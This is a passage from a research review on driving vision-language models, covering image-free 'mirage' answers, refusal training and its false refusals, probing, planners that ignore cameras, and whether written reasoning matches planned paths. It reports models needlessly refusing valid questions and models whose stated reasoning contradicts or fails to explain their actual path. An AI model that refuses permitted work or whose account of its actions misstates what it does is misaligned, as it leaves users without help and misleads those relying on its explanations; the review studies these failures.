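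| Training examples | Mirages on blank pictures | Mirages on wrong pictures of the same kind | Mirages on unrelated pictures | False refusals on the right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right pictures only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and blank pictures | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right pictures and both wrong kinds | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
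| All four kinds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Right pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning only on questions paired with the right pictures taught the model to answer almost everything. It still read the images, and its accuracy on those pictures rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. Developers often adapt general models to driving with question-and-answer pairs about valid road pictures, and this result suggests that doing so could make mirages more common.

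Training the model to decline unanswerable questions about a valid image did not help much either. It needed training on invalid images, and each kind of training mostly fixed the matching kind of failure.

Ahmed and colleagues' theory supports their method less than it seems to. They prove that adding a certain contrast term to the loss rules out every model that ignores the image, provided the image carries some information about the answer. The term compares how much each candidate picture raises the probability of the right answer over a blank picture. When they trained a model directly on this term, the mirage rate stayed near its original level. The probability given a blank picture is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out of the comparison and training on the term never changes it. The theorem does not cover the similarity score they used instead.

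It is also unclear how much the contrast step contributes. By itself, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. On one random seed, the refusal step alone gave a mirage rate of 6.1% with 22.2% false refusals, while both steps together gave 6.0% with 29.2% false refusals. The refusal examples appear to account for nearly all of the improvement.

### What a false refusal costs in a moving car

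Models trained with TIDE also decline more often when the picture is fine. Across the four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the false refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, compared with 2.6% before training. For one version of InternVL3-8B it reached 44.3%, and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Depending on the random seed, the same training can therefore produce a usable model or one that often refuses needlessly, so a developer would have to measure each trained copy. Lowering the probability of the refusal's first word after training cut one copy's false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, but raised its mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%.

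The ten test domains include medical images, documents, text in photographs and university-level problems, but not driving. The method carried over to subjects that the researchers left out of training, and to a separate general test set, MMStar, where mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. This makes some transfer to road scenes plausible, but road scenes have two features that make declining harder.

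Camera failures are rare, so even a low false refusal rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one question in 1,000 comes with a black frame. At 14.8%, the average false refusal rate of the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B copies, the model would refuse about 148 questions with good pictures for each black frame it correctly refused. At 3.5%, it would refuse about 35. An engineer could not treat such refusals as evidence of a broken camera, and a passenger would soon ignore them.

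A refusal also has to lead to some action. When a radiology model declines, a doctor can read the X-ray, but a car keeps moving, so another part of the system has to steer it in the meantime. If the language model only writes explanations, a false refusal means the passenger misses one. If it plans the path, a false refusal may make the car brake for no reason, which is dangerous in traffic, or pass control to a person who was not expecting it.

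Black frames alone can be handled more simply. In the table above, training on correct and blank pictures eliminated mirages on blank pictures and caused no false refusals in 500 questions, so the true false-refusal rate is probably below about 0.6%. Ordinary software can also detect a completely black frame before it reaches the model, much as Robust Agentic Utilization checks images for damage before they reach an object detector.

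Training a model to decline is harder when it receives the wrong picture of the right kind, as happens in a car when a feed freezes or cameras are swapped. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TIDE lowered the mirage rate on such pictures only from 37.5% to 24.4% on average, compared with 73.9% to 0.4% on blank pictures. The failures were most common with chest X-rays, which all look alike. Road pictures look alike too, and a question such as "What should the car do?" fits any of them, so the model could not tell from the question that the picture is ten seconds old. Comparing timestamps or successive frames would be a better check than anything the model could learn from a single picture.

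Some refusals on valid pictures are appropriate, though. Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid pictures by increasing amounts and gave them to a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with the refusal step alone. It declined 22.2% of the sharp pictures and 74.8% of the most blurred ones, while the original model declined 9.8% and 27.4%. Dividing accuracy by the share of questions answered gives a rough measure of how reliable the remaining answers were. For the trained copy it was about 65% on sharp pictures and 59% on the most blurred, and for the original it fell from about 50% to 32%. Training had included no blurred pictures, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how to spot a black frame. Declining more often as the picture degrades would be useful in fog or rain, but the confidence scores of Qwen3.5-9B did not show a similar response to glare.

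The closest test in driving comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who also trained models on their paired questions, with "abstain" as the target answer whenever a necessary view or moment was missing. The images were unaltered nuScenes frames, so the models had to notice missing evidence and could not rely on visible damage. Further training stages taught them to locate the evidence and to respond differently to the two versions of a question. Gemma-4-12B then answered, abstained and located all the evidence correctly on 63.29% of the pairs, nearly three times its score before training. Training can therefore teach a driving model to decline for lack of evidence, at least on scenes from the dataset it trained on.

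### Looking for the image inside the network

In these experiments, researchers infer from a model's answers whether it used the picture. They can also examine its internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. If it predicts accurately on new examples, the layer holds information about that property in an easily readable form.

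Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, asked whether mirages also happen when a picture is present. A single answer is not enough to tell, so they compared each model's responses with and without the picture. They labelled the response to the real picture mirage-like if both responses gave the same answer in similar wording, and non-mirage-like if the model had declined without the picture. They then paired differently worded versions of a question about the same picture, one with each label, and trained probes to tell the two labels apart.

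On these pairs, a simple probe on the main activations was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 91.8% and 77.4%, but a car produces one answer at a time and has no pair to compare. Probes found no such signal in the image encoder or the projection layer, so whatever distinguishes a mirage seems to arise in the language model.

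The results varied by test set, which led Ben-Levi and colleagues to propose two mechanisms. The model either answers from patterns in the text without representing a picture, or builds a false picture internally and answers from that. LLaVA-1.5's constant "going ahead" looks like the first mechanism, and the DriveBench answers that describe a vehicle in a black frame look like the second. But a model can write "no visible indicators of turning" without representing anything visual, so an answer's wording doesn't show which mechanism produced it. The researchers leave the causal test to future work. Their label is also imperfect, because a model may read a picture correctly and give the answer it would have guessed without it.

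In practice, the probes detected mirages less well than training did. Ahmed and colleagues ran the released code on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured 13.1% mirages and 26.8% false refusals, compared with 6.4% and 22.2% for TIDE's refusal step under the same judge.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) looked for road concepts inside models small enough to run in a car. They tested six models with under 4 billion parameters each, including DriveFusionQA, which is tuned for driving (two training variants of one model are counted separately). They used the driving simulator CARLA to make sets of images that differed in only one respect: whether an object was present, how many objects there were, where one object stood relative to another, or which way an object faced. They trained a probe at every layer,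 from the image encoder to the end of the language model.

An object's presence was easy to read from the middle of the encoder onwards, but no layer had a clear direction in its activations for whether an object faced left or right. At short range, the encoder's spatial layout sometimes held the left-right information indirectly. Every concept, even presence, quickly became harder to read as distance increased.

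Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish two failures. In a *perceptual failure*, the probe cannot detect the information, so the language model has little information to base its answer on. In a *cognitive failure*, the probe detects the information, but the model still answers wrongly. However, a successful probe does not prove that the model uses that information. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, notes this limit of its own probes and separately tests whether the model uses the information by intervening in the model. A cognitive failure may therefore mean that the information is present in the network but does not affect the answer.

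Perceptual failure may help to explain the DriveBench scores. Whether a car is going ahead or turning depends partly on which way it faces. If a small model barely encodes orientation, a clear photograph will not help it do better than always answering "going ahead", so replacing the photograph with a black frame will not lower its score. This is only a possibility, since the probed models are much smaller than GPT-4o and the pictures came from a simulator. Perceptual failure would also limit what training to decline can achieve. TIDE teaches a model to refuse when the picture does not match the question. A sharp photograph with a distant pedestrian matches a question about that pedestrian, so the model would still answer, even if none of its layers had encoded the pedestrian.

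## A planner trained without cameras that scores as well as one with them

When the image is missing, a model that only answers questions has little to rely on besides the wording. A driving VLA has a better substitute, because its prompt also contains ego and route inputs such as the car's speed and recent path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained the same model many times, leaving out different inputs each time, to find out how much each input contributes to the planned path. The version that never received a camera image scored as well on the usual planning metrics as the version that received every input.

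### One model, trained on different inputs

Removing inputs cleanly requires data that keeps them apart, so Song and colleagues built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's recorded human driving. It covers 61 types of scenario. The number of samples per type grows with the square root of its frequency in nuPlan, so rare scenarios take up more of DriveMind than of the original recordings. Each sample has four parts:

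- pictures from the car's cameras at a single moment;
- ego and route inputs as text, which give the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and the centre of the next stretch of road on its route;
- reasoning about lanes, traffic lights, signs, weather and nearby road users, ending in a driving decision;
- the path the human driver took over the next three seconds.

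The model receives the first two parts and learns to produce the other two. GPT-4.1 received the human driver's future path and wrote the reasoning under an instruction that "your tone should remain predictive". The model therefore learns to imitate justifications of a path already chosen. People reviewed about 5,000 samples and found only two that needed rewriting, so the justifications were plausible, but this doesn't show whether a model trained on them will plan from its own reasoning.

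Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each version of the data and tested the resulting models on 200 scenes from each of 14 scenario types. The open-loop score measures how closely a planned path follows the human driver's. The closed-loop score is based on a simulation of the car driving its planned path, which is checked for collisions, speeding and similar faults. The table shows both scores, out of 100, for planning three seconds ahead.

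| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15 |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55 |
| No images and no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45 |
| With reasoning, no motion history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09 |
| With reasoning, no motion history or current velocity | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27 |
| With reasoning, no ego or route inputs | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58 |
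| Original model without fine-tuning | 31.50 | 36.99 | 9.87 |

The planner without images scored 0.36 points above the full model on one measure and 0.16 on the other. With one result per version, these differences are best treated as a tie. The tie held for LLaVA-1.6, where the planner without images or reasoning was ahead by 0.8 and 1.5 points, and on hard scenes such as turns and lane changes (88.84 against 88.56 in closed loop). In scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the planner without images scored 95.06 and the full model scored 95.27.

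Removing the ego and route inputs hurt scores far more, which Song and colleagues take as evidence of a shortcut. This is weaker evidence than the tie between the planners with and without cameras, because even a planner that used its images perfectly would lose points without these inputs. The model sees pictures from only one moment, which hold little information about speed, yet two cars that start from the same point at 5 and 10 metres per second will be 15 metres apart after three seconds. Pictures also can't show whether the human driver intended to turn left. The same problem weakens the finding that removing these inputs lowered the open-loop score by 47 points on hard scenes and 18.5 on simple ones. Song and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on the text when driving is difficult, but the hard scenes include the turns, where a planner most needs to know the route, and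 the simple ones include standing still in traffic.

Without any ego or route inputs, the model lost 38 points in open loop but only 13 in closed loop, where it still scored more than twice as high as the model without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model presumably got some useful information from its images, but the study has no version trained without images or text, so the amount is unknown.

Song and colleagues then tried to repair the link between reasoning and path with reinforcement learning. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which generates several outputs for each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The fully trained model became slightly worse, scoring 91.74 in closed loop. This is limited evidence about reinforcement learning, because 90% of the reward was for matching the human driver's positions and speeds, 10% was for writing in the required format, and none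 depended on the content of the reasoning.

A further experiment added a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that were actually present. The models learned to mention more than 70% of them, yet small changes to the ego inputs still caused large errors in their planned paths. Training the model to write its reasoning first and then plan from that text didn't remove the dependence on ego and route inputs either.

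### What a recorded drive rewards

Some planners scored well without cameras even before language was added to them. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network on the car's past path, velocity and similar data, without camera or lidar input. On nuScenes it planned about as well as systems that used sensors, and it reduced the average distance from the recorded path by about 20%. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) attributed this result to the relatively simple driving in nuScenes, which lets a planner given the car's speed make little use of what it perceives.

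For DriveMind's sample prompt, simple arithmetic without camera images gets fairly close to the human driver's position. The car is moving at 3.72 metres per second through a gentle left curve, and the prompt gives the lane's speed limit as 3.24. If a planner keeps turning at the average rate of the past three seconds and slows evenly to the limit, after three seconds it ends up about 0.6 metres from where the human driver was. The average error at that point was 1.02 metres for the full model and 0.98 for the one without images. The calculation covers only one slow curve, so it proves little about traffic in general.

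The motion history also carries indirect information about the scene. A human driver who has seen a red light is often already braking at the test moment, and the prompt includes the falling speed. A planner without cameras can score well by continuing to brake, even though it cannot detect the light. This probably explains the pedestrian scenes too, since the prompt already describes a stationary car. If the model were driving, the history would record the results of its own earlier plans instead of a human's reactions to the scene.

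Open-loop scoring favours this kind of planning. Each test moment starts from where the human driver was, so a planner never has to recover from its own mistakes. The tolerance is also wide enough that a planned path could lie in the neighbouring lane without counting as a miss. At three seconds, a path counts as a miss only if some point on it is more than 6 metres from the human driver's position, and the lanes in the sample are 4.35 and 4.95 metres wide.

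The tie between the planners would mean less if Song and colleagues had reported only open-loop scores, but it appears in closed loop as well. Their closed-loop score is

gate × (5D + 5T + 4S + 5P + 2C) / 21 × 100,

where D is driving in the right direction, T is keeping enough time before a possible collision, S is obeying the speed limit, P is progress compared with the human driver's and C is comfort. The gate is zero if the car hits a road user through its own fault, leaves the drivable area or makes almost no progress, and it is halved for a single collision with an object.

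This test is harder but non-reactive, meaning other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The human driver got through that same traffic safely, so a path close to the human's will usually be safe too. Three seconds is also short enough that a planner that carries on as before will seldom reach anything it should have braked for. The closed-loop score therefore has some of the open-loop score's bias toward carrying on.

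*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), which introduces another planner, defends open-loop testing against the nuScenes results. It accepts that ego inputs make good nuScenes scores easy to get, but attributes this to the choice of test scenes and metrics, and points out that open-loop tests are quick to run. The defense is reasonable but limited. Open-loop scores can compare two planners that have the same ego inputs, but they can't show whether either one needs its cameras. Song and colleagues themselves attribute the good scores partly to the weakness of current tests.

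A planner can also get motion from a sequence of images. *VLG-Drive* (2026) describes a planner that receives visual input from three moments. After being retrained without the written motion history in its prompt, it still scored 87.85 out of 100 on NavTest, a test built from recorded driving. The large losses in DriveMind may therefore be due in good part to using images from only one moment.

### Changing the inputs of a trained planner

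Each row in the DriveMind table is a different model. The version without images shows that a planner can learn to reach the score without them, but the full model may reach the same score partly by using its cameras. Manalu and colleagues make the same objection about reasoning. Comparing models trained with and without reasoning shows whether learning to write it improves planning, but not whether a given model's path depends on the reasoning it has just written.

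Models with equal scores can also drive differently. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that models trained on counterfactual reasoning, which considers what would have happened under other circumstances, made fewer sideways manoeuvres than models trained without it. Reasoning in the training data can therefore change which manoeuvres a model chooses, although the paper raises the possibility that the text acts as another shortcut.

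Song and colleagues also propose, as their *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*, that models trained with current methods plan mainly from their ego and route inputs and largely ignore both the images and their own reasoning. The reasoning would then be a by-product, which could be grounded without being faithful to how the model plans.

To test trained models directly, they kept the ego and route inputs and replaced the images with those of a completely different scene. The planning scores stayed high, although a planner that relied on its cameras should have done much worse. This supports the hypothesis better than the training comparison does, since the model is the same before and after the swap. But the scores have the tolerances described above, so the swapped images could have shifted the path somewhat without lowering the scores much.

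#### Attention

The attention analysis used the model trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When a language model produces a token, each layer assigns weights to the earlier tokens that determine how much of each token's vector it uses. Song and colleagues summed these weights over the whole planned path and calculated the share that went to each part of the sequence.

| Part of the sequence | First-stage layers (%) | Middle layers (%) | Final layer (%) |
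|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.47 | 2.51 | 1.82 |
| Ego and route inputs | 11.52 | 17.93 | 26.97 |
| Generated reasoning | 17.11 | 21.12 | 19.37 |

While the model was writing its reasoning, by contrast, the images' share of attention rose from 2.91% to 11.52%. Song and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that the path relies almost exclusively on the ego and route inputs. While the model was writing the path, its reasoning received more attention than those inputs in the early and middle layers. In the final layer, the reasoning received about a fifth of the attention and other text roughly half. That other text presumably includes the instructions and the part of the path already written.

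Attention weights show where a layer takes its information from, but not how that information affects the output. A heavily weighted token may hold nothing that changes the next number in the path. Images can also affect the path indirectly. If the model uses them while writing "the light is red", the vectors for those words carry information from the images, so a path that draws on the words also draws on the images, even with almost no direct attention to them. Song and colleagues describe a high share of attention on the reasoning as a sign of a "correlational" link, and a low share is equally weak evidence that there is no link. Testing whether a link exists requires changing the input.

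#### The perturbation probe

Song and colleagues' other test needs no retraining. They alter the ego inputs slightly, leave the images unchanged and compare the new path with the old one. They reason that a planner grounded in the scene should plan nearly the same path, because the images still show the car's true situation.

In one version, adding a sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed moved the end of the planned path sideways by 8.71 metres for the reinforcement-trained model and 7.58 metres for a reimplementation of OmniDrive. Drifting at the added velocity for three seconds would move a car going 10 metres per second only 3 metres sideways. The models therefore seem to have amplified the change, perhaps by treating it as the start of a turn.

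The other version mirrored the sideways part of the motion history, so a car that had been merging from the left appeared to have merged from the right. Both models consistently reversed the direction of the planned manoeuvre. The reinforcement-trained model often wrote a correct argument for turning left and then planned a path to the right.

The contradictions between text and path are the most convincing result, since a passenger reading the text would have been told the opposite of what the car was about to do. The size of the deviation is harder to interpret as a measure of shortcut learning, because velocity is a legitimate input and a car that really is sliding sideways needs a different plan. The still images also can't show that a velocity is false. A planner that used its cameras well for traffic lights and pedestrians could therefore fail this probe. A better version would change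 the ego inputs in a way the images clearly rule out, such as a history of driving through a wall.

Most of these results come from models with 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4o showed the same disconnect without driving-specific training, so size alone probably doesn't remove it. However, they did not fine-tune a larger model. Li, Tian and colleagues separately report in *Drive-R1* that driving VLMs tend to use their history inputs as a shortcut without understanding the images.

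### Other planners and moving cars

The closest independent test of a released model is *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates Alpamayo-1.5 as NVIDIA published it. On 120 recorded clips, the researchers removed one input at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing the motion history changed how fast and how far the car planned to go about ten times as much as blacking out the cameras did. On 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about 12. Most of this gap disappeared for steering, because the cameras mattered much more to the car's direction than to whether it slowed down.

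This partly confirms the decoupling hypothesis and partly limits it. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly finds, by masking inputs, that driving VLAs plan mainly from vision and motion history together, and that the generated reasoning contributes almost nothing when both are present. It also finds that general-purpose VLMs produce near-zero or invented paths without images. Neither result is what we would expect if these models could plan without cameras. Song and colleagues' planner learned to do so because it was trained without them, while released models still seem to make some use of the images.

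Cercola and colleagues also tested how the model's dependence on motion history affects its driving when something blocks the road. In one closed-loop experiment, they took 38 reconstructed drives with a car ahead in the same lane and made that car stop at a point it had passed through in the original drive. The simulator rendered new camera views as the model's car approached, so the model could replan. In 24 of the scenes, the model had to brake to avoid a collision. It slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the stopped car in 13 of those 24. When the car ahead kept moving, there were no collisions.

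In separate simulated scenes, a linear probe could almost always tell from the model's visual representation whether an obstacle was present, yet the planned path hit the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away. The failure was therefore not simply one of detection. The path generator could also brake. When the researchers supplied the stopped car's exact position and penalised paths that reached it, without changing the model's weights, the 13 collisions fell to none. This is an example of the cognitive failure Theodoridis and colleagues describe.

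The researchers' recorded drives give a weaker result than the simulated ones. Across 273 moments with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). But most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and the driver didn't need to brake for them, so a good planner might show a similar pattern.

Removing the ego inputs does not solve the problem by itself. VaVAM, which plans from video without language or explicit ego inputs, ran into obstacles less often than Alpamayo-1.5 when Cercola and colleagues scored single plans. In closed-loop tests on the same scenes, the two models collided at the same rate, and VaVAM left the drivable surface in most runs. *MindDriver* (2026) describes a more promising model, which writes reasoning, generates an image of the expected future and then plans. Without ego inputs,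 it successfully completed 39.55% of its test drives in the CARLA simulator, which its developers call competitive with leading methods. They credit the reasoning, but the systems they compared also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

Letting statements about the scene influence a planner's path doesn't always improve the path, even when the statements are accurate. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) uses a VLM's estimate of the free distance ahead to limit the path of a planner with fixed weights. This helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing and made the driving worse in the others. A developer connecting the text to the steering would therefore also have to decide when the text should override the planner.

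That is hard to learn from existing recordings because human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes. Song and colleagues propose creating the missing examples by pairing the same text inputs with different images that call for different paths. They also propose penalising a model that follows motion history taken from another scene. They leave both to future work.

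## Whether the car does what its explanation says: editing the text and the scene

Song and colleagues showed that a model they had trained could write an argument for turning left and then plan a path to the right. Manalu and colleagues looked for similar gaps in the released versions of four models, AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They changed a model's written reasoning to see whether the planned path changed, and they changed the scene to see whether both the reasoning and the path changed. They conclude that the text and the path are only weakly linked, but this conclusion fits some of the four models much better than others. In some other 2026 studies, replacing the text drastically changed a model's decisions.

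### Changing the text and keeping the scene

A driving VLA writes its reasoning before it plans, so an experimenter can replace the text at that point and let the model plan from the replacement. The camera images, motion history and route stay the same. Manalu and colleagues tried five replacements:

- no text at all;
- meaningless tokens, as many as in the original text;
- a rewritten decision, in which a language model turns, for example, a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right;
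- a negated decision, in which a fixed template turns stopping for a pedestrian into carrying on because the path is clear;
- a decision sentence from another scene.

They measured the effect with *average displacement error* (ADE), the average distance between matching points on two paths:

ADE = (1/H) Σ ‖w_h − w′_h‖,

where each path has H points, w_h on one path and w′_h on the other. Researchers usually compare a planned path with the human driver's. Here both paths come from the same model, one planned from its original text and one from the edited text. A larger value means that the edit moved the path further. It doesn't show which way the path moved or whether the new path was worse.

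Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also gave the model a paraphrase of its own reasoning for each scene, and subtracted the shift that the paraphrase caused:

effect = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original).

An effect of zero means that the edit moved the path no more than a rewording did. Measuring how far each model's path moved when the camera images were blanked gives a scale for these effects. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved its path 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did, while blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres. The effect of the text was therefore about 19% of the effect of losing the cameras.

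The table gives all the effects in metres. The scenes come from the validation sets of DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349 recorded driving events).

| Model and dataset | No text | Meaningless tokens | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
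| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text in the usual place, but its content mattered little. Removing the text or replacing it with meaningless tokens moved their paths by about 16% of the camera effect on average, while changing the decision moved them by about 3%. Changing ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets.

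Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning. All three changes of decision moved its path by 14% to 19% of the camera effect. Deleting its text had almost exactly the same effect as paraphrasing it (0.005 metres). The model's own sentence therefore seems to add little to what the planner already gets from the images, motion history and route, while a sentence that conflicts with those inputs can change the path. The original sentence, if a passenger read it, could have changed the car's path but, in most cases, probably didn't.

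Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly only to the rewritten decision. Manalu and colleagues say that the two Alpamayo models differ only in their final training, which for Alpamayo-1.5 included reinforcement learning. *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also lists a stronger underlying model and more training data among the differences. Reinforcement learning may therefore not be the only reason Alpamayo-1.5 is influenced more by its text.

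Whether 19% is small is debatable. Blanking the cameras removes everything the model can see of the road, whereas rewriting a sentence changes one decision. If the decision was to nudge over by half a metre, a planner that followed its text perfectly would move its path by only about a metre to obey the opposite instruction. If the decision was to stop, it would move the path many metres. It would be better to compare the change in path with the usual distance between the model's paths for the two decisions.

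### Removing the object that the text names

The other experiment tested whether the reasoning depends on the scene. Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model gave as the reason for its decision, erased it from the camera images, and ran the model again from the start to get new reasoning and a new path. They kept the motion history and route the same.

To erase an object, software extracted its name from the model's sentence, located it in the images, and traced its outline through every frame and camera view that showed it. People checked and corrected the outlines. An image-editing model called ObjectClear then filled in the background and removed traces such as shadows and reflections. Five people rated three editing methods and gave ObjectClear the highest average, 4.61 out of 5. The researchers discarded scenes in which, for example, a car had disappeared but the red glow of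 its tail lights remained.

The edited scenes were built around 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. In the cases examined, the new reasoning no longer cited the missing object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that these models use the cameras when they write their explanations. A model that mentioned a stopped truck only because stopped trucks are common in its training text would sometimes have kept mentioning it after it was removed.

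The path did not always change with the text, so the new text could misdescribe the new path. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. After the researchers erased the truck, the model wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, or how far paths moved on average after an object was erased.

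The experiment also covers only objects that the models had noticed and named. Erasing these objects would not show whether a model had overlooked a pedestrian or slowed down for a reason it never wrote about.

### Whether the stated direction matches the path

Manalu and colleagues also compared text and path without editing anything. For scenes in which a model's reasoning committed it to moving left or right, they checked which side the planned path ended on.

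| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8 |

ORION committed to a direction too rarely to give a result. Random guessing would agree with the path about half the time, so both Alpamayo results are indistinguishable from chance. The median distance between the endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths was 0.01 metres.

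The way the researchers measured direction may explain part of this. Many of Alpamayo's sentences describe small nudges within a lane, but the side on which a path ends also depends on the shape of the road. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that stays in its lane ends up about 2.5 metres to one side after 50 metres, which would hide a half-metre nudge in the other direction. Measuring the path against the centre of the lane would separate the nudge from the bend. Still, a passenger who read "nudge left" would expect some movement to the left, and Manalu and colleagues found no reliable sign of it.

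AutoVLA's sentences seem to describe larger manoeuvres, since its paths for "left" and "right" ended 7.06 metres apart at the median. Yet when the researchers rewrote its decisions on the same dataset, the end of the path moved only 0.39 metres more than it did for a paraphrase. The comparison is rough, because many of the rewritten decisions concern speed rather than direction. Still, if the text controlled the path, reversing the text should have moved the path much further. More likely, the text and the path both follow the driving instruction in the prompt. In that case, the text would be a good guide to where the car is going but would not reliably explain why.

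Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction, by contrast, was useless for predicting its path, but editing its text changed the path. The edits covered speed as well as direction, so the model may follow its text more closely for speed than for direction.

### Blanked cameras and the planner without cameras

Blanking the cameras moved the four models' paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, and the ends of the paths by 4.9 to 9.4 metres. This can be true even though Song and colleagues' planner scored as well without cameras as with them.

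Song and colleagues trained their planner without images, whereas Manalu and colleagues removed the images from models trained with them. Song and colleagues also scored paths against a human driver's, while Manalu and colleagues measured how far a path moved from the model's own earlier path. A path can move by a metre or two and keep a similar score. Some of the movement may also come from disrupting the model rather than from losing the information in the images, as it probably did when Xie and colleagues blacked out DriveLM-Agent's pixels.

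Manalu and colleagues did not remove the motion history, which affected Alpamayo-1.5's planned speed far more than the cameras did in Cercola and colleagues' test. The camera response in the table is large compared with the effect of the text, but it may be small compared with the effect of the motion history.

Manalu and colleagues report how far the paths moved when the cameras were blank, but not what the models wrote. That text would connect their study most directly with the black-image test in DriveBench. If Alpamayo-1.5 wrote "keep lane since the road is clear" when given a blank image, its explanation would be a mirage, even though the same model correctly stops mentioning a truck that has been removed from an ordinary photograph. An edited photograph still shows a road and resembles the training images, unlike a blank image, so the object-removal result can't settle what the models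 do when a camera fails.

### Replacing the text while the car is driving

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues replaced the reasoning text of ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 in the CARLA simulator. To check their method, they took out each model's own text and put it back, and the paths stayed exactly the same in all 24 experiments. They also measured whether a path became longer or shorter, which average displacement error (ADE) doesn't show.

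Replacing ORION's text changed its driving, but the changes were unrelated to the text's meaning. Among the texts the researchers wrote by hand for an empty road, only the one telling the car to accelerate made it brake more than usual. They then took a text ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step, which shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. Randomly shuffling the words of that text made almost no difference, with the path shorter in 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 metres. Replacing the text with the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened the path by 0.846 metres, nearly twice as much as the coherent text did.

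*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, proposes that changing irrelevant text should leave the path stable, a test that ORION fails here. *ORION* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, presents its paths as following the reasoning instruction and describes its interpretability as surprising, based on examples in which the text and the path agree. They do often agree. In the simulator, the speed that the text called for was compatible with the planned speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. But two outputs can agree because the model computes both from the same images, without either causing the other.

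Alpamayo-1.5 adjusted its planned path to fit the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a stopped car shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.391 metres, text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.346 metres, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.083 metres. The effect of the stopped-car text added up as the car drove, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than one without the text. The acceleration text had no clear effect over the same period. Alpamayo-R1's responses to replaced text were three to five times weaker than those of Alpamayo-1.5, and the two models rank in the same order in Manalu and colleagues' results.

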